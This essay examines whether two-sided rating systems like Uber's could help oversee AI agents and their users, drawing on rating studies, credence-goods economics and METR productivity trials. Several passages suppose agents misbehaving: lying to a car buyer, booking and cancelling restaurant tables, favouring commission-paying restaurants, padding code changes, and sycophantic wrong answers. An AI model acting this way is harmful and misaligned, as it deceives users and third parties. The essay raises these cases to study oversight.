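# Two-sided rating systems as a model for overseeing AI agents and their users

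## How two-sided ratings work, and the argument for applying them to AI agents

In a two-sided rating system, both parties to a transaction rate each other, and the scores affect later transactions. Ride-hailing, home-sharing and freelance platforms use such systems so that strangers can deal with one another. On a ride-hailing platform, for example, a low enough average rating can shut out either a driver or a passenger. Companies now deploy AI agents, which are AI models set up to carry out tasks with tools, over many steps and with limited supervision. These agents also work for strangers, so they and their users might rate each other in the same way, and the scores might help with overseeing both. Whether the scores would help depends on what makes two-sided ratings work among people.

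### An Uber trip

While waiting for an Uber, a passenger can see the driver's average rating. After the trip, the passenger and driver can each rate the other from one to five stars, according to Uber's *How star ratings work*. If the passenger gives fewer than five, the app may ask why. In its *Rating FAQs*, Uber says that five stars mean a trip without issues and one star typically means a serious problem. The driver may consider whether the passenger was ready at the kerb, treated him and the car with respect, or pressed him to do anything unsafe. Ratings are anonymous, so the driver can see his average change but cannot tell which passenger changed it. A new rating counts towards the passenger's average only after seven days, a delay that Uber attributed to privacy and security in *Driver Access to the Platform* (2023).

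The driver's score is the plain average of his last 500 ratings, so an established score changes slowly. If a driver has a perfect 5.0 over 500 ratings, each one-star rating lowers the average by 0.008, and it would take 63 of them among his last 500 to bring the score below 4.5. A driver with only twenty ratings, all five-star, would fall below 4.5 after three. Uber tells new drivers to expect their average to fluctuate over the first 50 to 100 trips.

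Uber does not count a low rating if the passenger's complaint concerns the price, the traffic, a bad map or a mechanical fault, nor does it count one- and two-star ratings from riders it considers abusive. It also looks for riders who consistently give low ratings and discards those ratings, along with complaints about the behaviour of fellow passengers (Uber, 2023). Cancelled trips get no rating. In most of these exclusions, Uber is in effect deciding that the driver did not cause the complaint. It can decide this for whole categories of complaint because car rides go wrong in a few familiar ways.

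A driver can lose his living over the ratings that remain after these exclusions. Each city has a minimum rating. In Minneapolis and St Paul it was 4.5 in 2023, which Uber called the lowest in the country. The World Economic Forum's *Uber will start deactivating riders with low ratings* (2019) gave 4.6 as the minimum for drivers generally, and a driver has since brought a discrimination suit over that cut-off. Uber warns drivers by email and text when they come near the minimum. If a driver falls below it, Uber suspends his account until he completes a quality improvement course. He then has several trips to raise his rating, and Uber removes him permanently if he fails. In Colorado, under Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2025), he has 30 days to appeal, and Uber must ordinarily answer within 14 days.

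Riders had little to fear from a low rating until 2019, when Uber announced in *Safety and respect for all* that those in the United States and Canada could, like drivers, lose access if their rating fell significantly below average. Riders first receive advice, such as to be polite, take their rubbish with them and not ask the driver to speed, and get several chances to improve. "Respect is a two-way street, and so is accountability", the company wrote. Both sides now risk losing access, but drivers have more at stake because they would lose income, while riders would lose a convenience.

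Star ratings are also only one of the ways Uber supervises its drivers. The company screens their driving and criminal records, and compares a live photograph with the one on file. A human reviewer handles reports of assault separately, and Uber can remove a driver after one serious incident. If complaints about someone's driving trigger a review, Uber may check data from the phone's sensors to see whether the driver is safer than passengers suggest. The ratings cover everyday conduct, so applying them to AI agents would copy only part of Uber's system.

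Product reviews run in one direction. Buyers rate a product, and later buyers may read their reviews, but the manufacturer has no interest in how the buyers behaved. Two-sided ratings suit transactions in which each party is exposed to the other, as when a host hands over the keys to a flat or a driver lets a stranger sit behind him. Star ratings also don't mean the same thing in both kinds of system. Uber warns in *Rating Your Driver* that four stars is not an above-average score for a driver, whatever it may mean on a hotel or restaurant site.

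### What the scores do

Holtz and Fradkin (2020), in *Tit for Tat?*, describe a family that has booked an Airbnb in Barcelona and cannot be sure the flat matches its description, and a driver starting a shift who cannot know who will get into the car. Ratings help people in this position choose among strangers. They also give both parties a reason to behave well, because each party's rating follows them into later dealings. The platform can use ratings to find out whom it should help, warn or remove, which a single host or guest could not work out from the few transactions they see.

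Economic theory covers the incentive most fully. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as a form of capital with two dimensions. The level *F* is how favourable the ratings are, and the maturity *M* is how much evidence supports them. Together they determine *v*(*F*, *M*), the volume of business others entrust to the holder, which does not fall when either increases. A driver rated 4.9 over 500 trips has the same *F* as one rated 4.9 over 20 trips, but a much higher *M*.

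Cheating a customer uses this capital up. Write *G* for what the cheat gains at once, *L* for the value of the future business that he forfeits, *κ* for the cost of getting back into trade afterwards, and *P* for any financial penalty. In simplified form, reputation keeps him honest only while

*G* < *L* + *κ* + *P*.

An accurate score may therefore fail to restrain its holder if the holder has little future business to lose or can easily start again. The inequality doesn't depend on the holder being human, so it could also apply to software, but only if somebody stands to lose *L*.

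### Who the driver is when the driver is an AI

Some Uber customers can already travel in a self-driving Waymo car, and Uber prompts them to rate the ride at the end as they would any other. Their stars go to "the ride", and it is no longer clear whom the rating is meant to encourage. There is also no driver to rate the passenger. Under its own rules for riders, Waymo charges $50 to a rider who reports a mess during the ride and $100 for a first mess that goes unreported. For later ones, it charges up to the cost of cleaning, and the mess can affect the rider's "account standing".

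Agents that book travel or write code have more parties behind them. Take a travel company that offers its customers an agent to arrange their trips. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model. The operator, here the travel company, deploys the model as a product, gives it standing instructions and connects it to booking tools. The user is the customer who sets it a task, and the agent carries the task out. There are also third parties whom nobody asks for a rating, such as the hotel that receives a muddled booking or the stranger who receives the agent's emails. (Uber does not poll cyclists, either.)

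A human driver does the driving, can decide to drive differently tomorrow, loses income if his score falls, and has a legal name and an account on which a court or a platform can act. At the travel company, these roles are split between different parties. The agent does the work, but the developer and the operator receive the income and can change how the agent works. The developer can retrain the model, and the operator can rewrite the instructions or switch to a different model. Because agents are not legal entities, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "identity binding", a procedure that authenticates a person or company and links it to an agent or to the agent's actions, without necessarily making the name public. It also proposes certificates of an agent's behaviour and properties, and an agent ID to hold such information. A driving licence serves many of these purposes for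 a human driver.

"The driver" has no single counterpart in the case of an AI agent, which creates a practical problem. Suppose an agent books a hotel for the wrong week and the user gives it one star. The model may have misread the date, the operator's booking tool may have swapped the day and the month, the user may have typed the wrong week, or the hotel's site may have displayed a room it did not have. The rating is the same in every case. For car rides, Uber's exclusions separate out known causes: the map, the traffic and the other passengers. Somebody would have to draw up a similar list for agents. The most likely candidate is the operator, which runs the service, keeps the records and can bar a user, much as Uber does, but the operator may also have caused the error.

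The passenger's role is easier to assign. It belongs to the user, at least when the user is a person. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) expect agents to hand work to other agents far more often in future. They also consider agents that hand work to people, in which case a person might one day be the driver and an AI agent the passenger.

### Why ratings look attractive for overseeing agents

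Even so, there are good reasons to apply two-sided ratings to AI agents. Ratings take little effort, since a person can give one with a tap and software can give them routinely. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Cairn, a service in which an agent looks up the reputation of a data source, a tool or another agent before using it and adds a rating to a shared log afterwards.

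Ratings also come from real use. The reputations of AI systems have rested largely on benchmarks, which are standardised tests, and on word of mouth. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (2025) calls the latter "vibes" and predicts that performance on actual jobs will count for more. Because benchmark tasks are devised in advance, some important failures will show up only when users bring their own tasks, however incomplete or unclear.

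Ratings also continue for as long as people use the agent, so they should in principle reflect any decline in its behavior after release. Even a developer who tests a model thoroughly before release may know little about how it behaves once an operator has given it new instructions and connected it to a payment system.

The most distinctive advantage of two-sided ratings is that they also score the user. Testing a model can't reveal which of its future customers intend to use it for fraud. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent that does what such a customer asks may damage its own record. A user score would place at least part of the blame on the customer who deserves it. It would also let an operator be wary of a person who had misused agents elsewhere, as a driver may be wary of a passenger with a bad rating.

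Scores could also regulate how much freedom an agent has, whereas Uber's minimum rating only determines whether someone can stay on the platform. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, an agent's public record, from trust, the private threshold someone sets before handing over a particular task. Under their "graduated authority", an agent that has earned little trust would work with caps on the value of its transactions and mandatory oversight, while one with a high reputation would work with minimal intervention. If an agent's score dropped suddenly, the system would immediately revoke its access permissions.

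### Existing proposals

Reputation systems for AI agents are now a common proposal. An earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), calls a robust reputation system critical to overcoming common market failures, because a good reputation should be worth more over time than the gains from a single deception. It suggests building the system from verifiable credentials, which are cryptographically signed statements that work like a digital licence or certificate. For example, a marketplace signs a statement about a seller agent's track record. The agent keeps the statement, and a later buyer that trusts the marketplace can check the signature and rely on it. Regulators could revoke credentials, and might even make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. Part of the motive is that autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often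 too fast for a human to oversee them as they act.

Loyal Agents, a collaboration between Stanford and Consumer Reports, follows a more familiar model, the independent testing body. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* describes a plan for an open and neutral rating service that would tell users how well an agent performs and what level of legal duty, such as care or loyalty, it achieves. The project is also developing AI judges, language models that grade other models' conduct against written criteria, so these ratings would not come from customers.

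*Agentic Enterprise* (2025) describes a possible market of specialised agents. Users would leave feedback after each task, giving developers a reason to improve their agents. *AgentReputation* (2026), which covers only software engineering, ties an agent's reputation to the kind of work and to how the evidence for that reputation was verified, so a good record in one task does not automatically carry over to another. Client feedback is also one source of trust in Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a public blockchain standard for registering agents and recording feedback on them.

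All of these score the agent but not its human customer. Proposals to rate in both directions are rare. The nearest is a single paragraph in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, where Tomašev and colleagues write that people should be able to check the reputation of agents while "maintaining their own reputational standing", as a guard against fraud and exploitation. They would also have agents query or reject doubtful requests, and have audits distinguish an agent's failures from a user's bad intent, so that a trustworthy agent isn't blamed for a malicious instruction. The paragraph includes no scheme for rating the human, and no details of who would give the score or for what.

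The Agent Rating Protocol, a minor scheme from the company AB Support, uses two-sided ratings, but both sides are agents. In the version that ClawKit lists as *agent-rating-protocol*, two agents that have done business score each other on quality, reliability, communication, value and safety, and neither sees the other's scores until both have committed them. AB Support's *Agent Rating Protocol v2* (2026) adds a composite score inspired by the FICO credit score. Its general-purpose formula gives more weight to components with more evidence behind them and gives no score to agents with fewer than five ratings, which is one way to account for a rating's maturity as well as its level.

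### The argument in five premises

Little has been written about ratings between AI agents and users, so the argument that they would help to oversee both has to be put together from its parts. The scores must be good evidence of conduct. If they are inaccurate, or differ for people who behave the same way, they mislead the strangers who use them to choose whom to deal with and the platform that uses them to decide whom to remove. The scores must also have an effect, which they will not have if the party that receives a bad score cannot improve or can leave the score behind. The argument therefore needs five premises.

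1. Each side can judge the other, so that the user can tell whether the agent did its work well and the agent can tell whether the user behaved properly.
2. Each side reports its judgement candidly.
3. The scores treat like parties alike.
4. The rated party responds to its score by behaving better.
5. The score stays attached to whoever is responsible for the conduct.

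## What a user can judge about a driver and about an AI agent

An Uber passenger sits in the car for the whole trip, so he should be a fair judge of the driving. Athey, Castillo and Chandar (2019) checked this in *Service Quality in the Gig Economy*, using data from drivers' phones. They analysed about 7.85 million trips from early 2017 on UberX, Uber's main service, in and around central Chicago. While the app was open, the phone logged its location, speed and acceleration every two seconds. From these logs they calculated how often a driver braked or accelerated hard, and how fast he went compared with other UberX cars on the same stretch of road. They could also tell whether he was handling his phone or had mounted it. To compare similar trips, they sorted them into 245,760 combinations of origin, destination and time of the week, and adjusted for each driver's usual rating.

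Passengers gave lower ratings for worse driving, but the differences were tiny. A trip's rating was 0.004 stars lower on average when hard braking was one standard deviation more frequent, and 0.006 stars lower when phone handling was. When a trip exceeded its estimated time by one standard deviation, the rating was 0.023 stars lower, nearly six times the difference for hard braking. These figures are all small because most trips get five stars, but their relative size suggests that passengers notice or mind a delay more than a hard stop.

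A single rating also depends far more on who gives it than on who receives it, because some passengers are harder to please. Among drivers and passengers with more than 20 trips, the passenger accounted for 30% of the variation in ratings and the driver for about 5%. Averaging ratings from many passengers removes much of this effect. On these figures, if passengers and drivers are matched roughly at random, lasting differences between drivers would account for about half of the variation in averages of 20 ratings and 96% in averages of 500.

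Uber's 500-rating average therefore measures something about the driver quite precisely, though it may be his conversation or the state of his car as much as his driving. Driving is evidently part of it. In the final version of the study, which covered 6.9 million rides, the drivers whom Uber removed for persistently low ratings had driven significantly worse than average, according to Stanford's *How Uber steers its drivers toward better performance* (2025). Drivers who merely received a warning began to drive more steadily and handle their phones less. The published paper, *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, found UberX driving comparable to that of Chicago's licensed taxi drivers, who must take a two-week course and pass an exam. (The 2019 draft had put UberX slightly ahead.)

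Passengers can judge a driver reasonably well, at least when many ratings are combined. Car rides are alike, and the passenger sees each one from start to finish. But the user of an AI agent usually sees only the final result, and the agent's tasks may have little in common.

### Complaints that never become ratings

Even a customer who knows that something went wrong may not report it in a rating. In 2015 the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that a much larger share of eBay buyers complained than left negative ratings (reported in Keser and Späth, 2020, *The Value of Bad Ratings*), even though sellers had no direct way to retaliate. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business notes that leaving negative feedback takes more effort than staying silent, and that at least one seller has sued a buyer over it.

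eBay's own score for a seller, "percent positive", divided the positive ratings by all ratings, so buyers who stayed silent dropped out of it. Nosko and Tadelis proposed an "effective percent positive", which divides the positive ratings by all transactions. Suppose two sellers each complete 100 sales. One receives 80 positive ratings and one negative, the other 50 positive and one negative. On eBay's measure they look almost identical, at 98.8% and 98.0%. On the effective measure they score 80% and 50%.

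However, a missing rating doesn't mean the same thing on every platform. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) notes that eBay buyers are less likely to leave a rating after a bad experience. In Chicago, passengers were slightly more likely to rate a trip with hard braking or a long delay. Only 30% of the Chicago trips received a rating, compared with around 60% under an earlier version of the app that showed a rating screen after every trip. An operator of AI agents would have to find out whether its own users are more or less likely to leave a rating after a bad experience.

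People trust others less when they can't tell what a missing rating means. Keser and Späth had pairs of players meet over 20 rounds. One player could send money, which the experimenters tripled, and the other could return some of it. The sender could then rate the partner, and later senders saw the record. Senders who could only rate positively or not at all sent significantly less than those who could also rate negatively. A missing rating might have meant that a partner had been mediocre, had kept everything, or had received no money.

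The eBay finding is fairly encouraging for the first premise, though, because the buyers who complained had noticed the problem and eBay had their complaints on file. An operator of an AI agent could likewise count refund requests, abandoned tasks and corrections alongside star ratings, but this doesn't help when the user hasn't noticed anything wrong.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can inspect a search good, such as clothes, before they pay. They can judge an experience good, such as wine, once they have tried it. They cannot judge a credence good well even after receiving it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the credence category in 1973, adding to an earlier classification by Phillip Nelson.

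Car repair is the standard example in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006). The customer can tell whether the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new part or only an adjustment. A dishonest mechanic can do more work than necessary or charge for work he never did. He can also do too little, though the customer is more likely to notice that. Medicine has the same problem. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Patients who could judge the advice, or had a family member who could, apparently had less surgery.

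Agents do work of every kind in this classification, often within a single task.

A restaurant booking is mostly an experience good, because the user finds out on arrival whether he has a table. He can't as easily tell whether another restaurant would have suited him better, or whether the agent chose this one because the restaurant pays the agent's operator a commission.

After an agent changes code to fix a bug, the user can run the program and see whether the bug is gone. Even a good programmer may miss a security hole until somebody exploits it, and a user who cannot program can judge little beyond whether the program runs. Like the mechanic who fits an unnecessary new part, an agent might rewrite 400 lines where changing one would have been enough, and if the operator charges by usage, the user pays for all 400.

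An answer to a tax question is almost entirely a credence good. People tend to ask because they don't know the rules. The tax office may accept the return whether or not the answer was right, and a user who has paid too much may never find out. A wrong answer that sounds confident and friendly could well get five stars, and a developer who trains a model on those ratings risks making it more sycophantic.

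A user who asks an agent for a literature summary can check whether the cited papers exist and whether a particular figure appears in them. But he can't find out whether the agent left out the most important paper without doing the reading he wanted to avoid.

Reputation may do little for the parts of a service that buyers cannot judge. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, ran a laboratory market with 936 participants in which sellers, but not buyers, learned whether each buyer needed a high- or a low-quality product. The 16 versions of the market varied whether sellers had to supply sufficient quality (liability), whether buyers could verify what they had received, whether buyers could recognise a seller from earlier rounds, and whether sellers competed. Liability made a crucial difference to the market's efficiency, while letting sellers build a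 reputation made little. An earlier experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran found that reputation helped with experience goods, whose quality buyers can judge after purchase.

Reputation in the credence-goods experiment was only a buyer's memory of how a seller had treated him. Public ratings might have done more to expose sellers who left the problem unsolved, since buyers noticed that. The ratings would have done less to expose sellers who supplied unnecessary quality, because many of their buyers would have been satisfied.

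### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

Experienced people can misjudge how much an AI has helped them, even with work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial paid 16 software developers to work on projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. Chance decided whether they could use AI on a given task. When they could, they were free to use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with the Claude models of the time.

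The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks on which they could use AI actually took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings than the developers, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The measured times came from the developers' own logs of each task, yet the developers still drew the wrong conclusion overall. One likely reason is that nobody does the same task twice, so a developer has to imagine doing the job without the AI to judge how much time it saved. A user who gives an AI a star rating for helpfulness has to do the same. These developers would presumably have rated the tools as time-savers.

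The AI tools used in the first trial are now well out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI appeared to cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for the newcomers, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others had declined to take part.

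So developers who believe today that AI saves them time may well be right, but it is less clear whether they can tell how much. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Seven respondents put the gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

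These studies concern speed and value, and don't test whether users notice mistakes. In the first trial, the code that projects accepted rarely contained mistakes, because other developers reviewed it to a high standard. Most users of an agent have no such reviewer. But time is among the easier things to judge about an assistant, since anyone can measure it with a clock. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson of the first trial than that AI slows developers down. Later results have so far supported this.

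### One serious failure in 10,000 tasks

Suppose, more favourably, that users recognise serious damage whenever it happens. Ratings may still miss it if it is rare. Take an agent that does serious damage, such as deleting a company's customer records, once in every 10,000 tasks. If *p* is the chance of damage in a single task, the chance that *n* rated tasks include at least one case is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

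With *p* at 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Rated tasks | Chance that they include a case of serious damage |
|---|---|
| 500 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

If Uber's window of 500 ratings applied to this agent, the window would contain no cases of the problem 95% of the time. To rule out a failure rate this high with 95% confidence, an operator would need about 30,000 rated tasks with no cases. If users rated as seldom as passengers did in Chicago, the agent would have to carry out around 100,000 tasks to collect that many ratings.

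A driver could never collect that many ratings, but a popular agent might do so in days, since thousands of copies can work at once. In this respect, agents are easier to assess than people. But the rated tasks must resemble the one the user has in mind. Thirty thousand faultless restaurant bookings are poor evidence of what an agent will do with access to a database. And if the developer updates the model halfway through, the first 15,000 tasks may be poor evidence about the new version.

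Users would also have to judge every one of those tasks correctly. If they recognised only half the cases of damage, the operator would need 60,000 clean ratings instead of 30,000. If one user in 1,000 wrongly reported serious damage, 30,000 tasks would produce about 30 false reports and three true ones. Those reports are still useful if somebody investigates all 33, but an average rating doesn't separate the true ones from the false ones.

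Average ratings are badly suited to showing rare harm, even when a user reports it. If an agent's rating were the average of its last 500 ratings, as an Uber driver's is, a single one-star rating would barely move it and would drop out after 500 more. The scale also limits how much a disaster can count, because the lowest rating a user can give is one star, whether the agent lost his customer records or booked his table for the wrong evening.

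An agent might do $100,000 of damage once in 10,000 tasks and otherwise earn five stars. Its long-run average would be 4.9996, although it would cost its users $10 a task in expected damage. Another agent might never do any damage, but be so long-winded that one user in 20 gives it four stars. It would average 4.95 and rank below the first.

An operator of agents would therefore need a separate channel for serious reports, like Uber's for assaults, with someone to read the logs.

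### Harm that the user doesn't see

More ratings reduce random error, but they don't help when the person harmed is not the one giving the rating. In the Chicago data, for example, passengers outside rush hour gave slightly lower ratings to drivers who went fast compared with other cars on the road. That penalty disappeared in the morning rush hour, when many passengers were presumably on their way to work, although cyclists, who don't rate the drivers, probably disliked fast cars as much then as at other times.

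An agent may even get a higher rating from its user by harming other people. An agent asked to find a table for Saturday could book at four restaurants and cancel three an hour before. One asked to get a good price for a used car could lie to the buyer about the car's history. In both cases the user gets what he wanted and may give five stars, and a competing agent that behaved decently would seem worse at its job. An operator could invite the restaurants and the buyer to comment, but they may not know they were dealing with an agent, let alone whose it was.

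Ratings can miss harm that appears late, because platforms ask for them when the transaction ends. A security flaw might be discovered after a year, and a mistaken tax deduction might be found in an audit after three, long after the user gave the agent five stars. The operator could let users revise their ratings or ask them again after six months. This would catch some cases, provided that the user had discovered the problem and traced it to the agent. It would do little to help remove a bad agent quickly, and the developer might have replaced the model in the meantime.

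### Faults that users can catch

Ratings can still be useful, because many of an agent's faults are common and easy to see. The agent may book the wrong date, exceed the budget, ignore an explicit instruction, give up halfway or hand over code that doesn't run. It may also be slow, or ask for information the user has already given. Users are often the best judges of such faults, since they know what they asked for.

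A fairly small number of ratings is enough to detect frequent faults. If an agent makes a visible mistake in one task out of 20, there is a 95% chance that 59 ratings will include at least one task with that mistake. Five hundred ratings would include about 25, enough to place the true rate between roughly 3% and 7% and to distinguish this agent from one that fails twice as often. Ratings could also reveal a bad update within a day or so. If mistakes jumped from 2% to 10% of tasks, the next 100 ratings would include around ten tasks with mistakes instead of two. The operator would have to check the latest ratings separately, because the average of the last 500 would fall by only 0.06 stars, even if every mistake earned one star.

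Agents are harder to compare than drivers. Athey and colleagues could match trips by place and time, and the type of trip explained only about 4% of the variation in ratings. The type of task probably matters more for agents. An agent used for difficult tax questions will disappoint more users than one that sets reminders, so ranking them together would reward agents for avoiding hard tasks.

Operators could make better use of what users know by asking narrower questions than how many stars the agent deserves. A user can say whether a booking was correct, but usually can't say whether tax advice was correct unless he is an accountant. The operator can also show him more of the work, such as the tests the agent ran or the papers it opened, which would turn part of a credence good into an experience good. Dulleck and Kerschbamer gave a cab ride in a strange city as an example of a credence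 good, since the passenger can't tell whether the driver is taking the shortest route. The Uber app records the route, which may have had a similar effect on rides. On airport trips, Uber drivers make fewer detours than taxi drivers, according to a study by Liu and colleagues that Athey and colleagues cite.

Someone else has to judge what the user can't see. An accountant could review a random sample of an agent's tax answers, and a security engineer could review a sample of its code, but either would need a very large sample to find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases. The operator could also be liable for the damage, as the sellers were in the version of the credence-goods experiment that worked. A user would then have a claim even if the error came to light years after he rated the agent.

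## Rating inflation

The second premise is that each side reports its judgement honestly. A user may know that an agent did poor work and still give it five stars, as people often seem to do with each other. The median eBay seller has 100% positive ratings, and even a seller at the tenth percentile has 98%. These scores could be deserved, since bad sellers tend to lose business and leave. Scores are more suspicious when they rise for years while customers show few other signs of being happier.

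### Nine years of rising scores

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studies a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. When a contract ends, the employer rates the worker from one to five stars on six points, including skill, communication and keeping to schedule, and can add a written comment. The platform combines the six ratings into one score. About 82% of employers leave a rating, whereas 30% of the Uber trips in Chicago were rated.

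The average score rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, with nearly half of that rise in 2007. Over the same nine years, the share of contracts with a perfect score went from 33% to 85%. (The paper's introduction gives the period for this second change as six years, but its charts show nine.) Scores also rose on a rival labour market, a home-sharing platform, a rental site and a platform for local services.

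Ratings can rise because the service has improved. The platform may have become better at matching employers with workers, or the weakest workers may have left. Changes in who used the platform seem to explain little, because scores rose similarly for new and experienced workers and employers, and for contracts under $100 and over $1,000. But everyone's work might have improved, so Filippas and colleagues compared star ratings with other signs of satisfaction that employers had less reason to inflate.

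For a time, the platform also asked employers privately whether they would hire the same freelancer again for a similar project, and told them it would not show the answer to workers or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of the employers who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Hardly any employers gave a good private rating and a bad public one. From June 2014, the platform instead asked employers how likely they were to recommend the worker, on a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, these private scores fell, while the public scores that the same employers gave for the same contracts rose slightly.

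The written comments go back much further. Filippas and colleagues trained a statistical model on 1,492 comments from the earliest calendar quarter in the data to predict the number of stars from a comment's wording. By early 2016, the quarterly average had risen from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the model predicted only 4.25 from the comments written then. On this estimate, 68% of the rise was inflation. Training the model on a larger set of later comments lowered the estimate to 57%.

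A third comparison tracks the ratings given with the same words over time, so it needs no model. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. In an earlier draft of *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) matched 7,300 pairs of identical sentences, one from each year. The 2015 sentences came with 0.11 more stars on average, about half of the overall rise of 0.21.

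All three estimates are probably too low, since employers exaggerate in writing too. One praised "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". The estimate of how much of the increase is due to inflation has also changed between versions of the paper. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) puts the share at 35% to 45% at least, and the abstract of the published version, *Reputation Inflation* (2022), attributes "much" of the increase to inflation. The later estimates can fairly be read as more than half.

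Because the scale stops at five, inflation leaves good and excellent workers with the same score, and readers can't correct for it as they could if every score rose by the same amount. Filippas and colleagues estimated that the share of variation in ratings that did not come from differences between workers rose from 32% in 2007 to 70% in 2016, assuming that workers' abilities remained equally spread out.

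### Why employers are generous

Filippas and colleagues explain this with a model in which some workers are good and others weak. A good worker is more likely to succeed at a job, but either may fail. The employer then gives a good or bad rating, which the next employer uses to decide how much to pay. Δ*w* is the pay a worker loses by getting a bad rating instead of a good one.

Employers gain some benefit *b* from telling the truth, perhaps only the satisfaction of being honest. They also bear a fraction *c* of the worker's loss, which differs from one employer to another. It may consist of guilt, or of the trouble that an angry worker can cause by complaining or refusing further work. After a failed job, an employer gives an honest rating only if

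*b* > *c* × Δ*w*.

After a successful job, there is no reason to lie.

Suppose everyone starts out honest. In the first round, some employers get poor work, and those with a high *c* decide honesty isn't worth it and give a good rating anyway. In the next round, other employers get poor work and face the same choice. The average rating climbs quickly, then more slowly, and then levels off. The real averages followed a similar curve.

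Filippas and colleagues also suggest that inflation reinforces itself. When nearly everyone has a five, a four, which would be a compliment if threes were common, looks like a warning and does the worker more harm. An employer who would once have given a four therefore gives a five, which makes low ratings scarcer and each remaining one more harmful.

In the basic model, inflation slows itself down rather than producing this spiral. It makes a bad rating less costly, because employers learn not to pay much extra for a good one. Suppose half the workers are good and succeed 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 20% of the time. If a successful job is worth $100 and all employers are honest, a worker with a good rating earns $68 and one with a bad rating earns $32. If almost nobody reports a failure, nearly all workers have good ratings and earn about $50, so the penalty for a bad rating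 falls from $36 to $18.

An appendix to the paper adds disasters, which only weak workers cause and employers always report. As employers stop reporting ordinary failures, a bad rating increasingly indicates a disaster. With the same success rates as before, a fifth of badly rated workers are good when all employers are honest, and none are when employers report only disasters. Badly rated workers are therefore paid less as inflation spreads. Whether the pay gap between well and badly rated workers also widens depends on how often weak workers cause disasters. The spiral is plausible, but it needs the extra assumption about disasters. Inflation itself only requires some employers to bear enough of the harm their bad ratings do.

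### When private scores became public

In March 2015, after collecting private scores for ten months, the platform announced that it would show each worker's average score on their profile. It updated the average only after every five new scores, so a worker could rarely tell who had given which score. The change helps to show what employers were worried about, because it gave them a new reason to be generous if they didn't want to damage a worker's prospects, but not if they were only afraid of an angry worker.

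The private scores began to rise at once, while the tone of the written comments barely changed. On the ten-point scale, they rose by about 0.13 more than the comments would have predicted. In the analysis that Filippas and colleagues prefer, the gap widened by 0.07 immediately and by another 0.01 each month. These changes are small, but the average was already above nine. According to the 2019 draft, it would reach the top of the scale at this rate about seven years after the change.

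The platform had always hidden both ratings until both were in or a deadline had passed, a design called simultaneous reveal. Workers could not respond to a bad rating with one of their own, so fear of retaliatory ratings cannot explain the result. Employers' sympathy for workers is a better explanation. Filippas and colleagues also allow that workers may have begun telling employers how much the private scores now mattered. Because the change affected the whole platform at once, the study had no control group and used the written comments as a comparison instead.

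Private ratings thus counter inflation only as long as raters believe that their ratings do the other party little harm. An operator of AI agents could use them to find and fix faults, and would probably get franker answers than from public stars. But if raters knew that the operator had begun to remove agents or freelancers because of their private scores, they would again have a reason to rate generously. Filippas and colleagues see a general tension here, since ratings need consequences to be worth having, but those consequences make them less informative.

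They doubt that a longer scale or additional questions would help for long. Quotas can work in some organisations. The US Army, for example, lets senior officers give a "most qualified" rating to no more than half of the people they assess. But a customer who rates one job at a time has no group to which a quota could apply.

### Ratings as a courtesy

Tom Slee, in *Lake Wobegon and the Panopticon*, sees generous ratings as part of an ordinary social relationship. Customers treat the rating like a guest book, writing something nice or nothing at all. He calls the result the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where all the children are above average. Yet service providers live in fear of a single bad rating. Slee calls this the Panopticon effect, after a prison designed so that inmates never know whether a guard is watching them.

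He wrote a simulation to test whether the two effects can coexist. In it, 240 customers repeatedly choose among 80 providers, who differ in competence and attitude. During a stay or visit, the two sides may have many small dealings in which each can be generous or selfish. Some customers return whatever treatment they get and leave no rating if they are dissatisfied. Other, demanding customers always take what they can and then rate honestly. Half the providers also return the treatment they get, and the other half tolerate anything.

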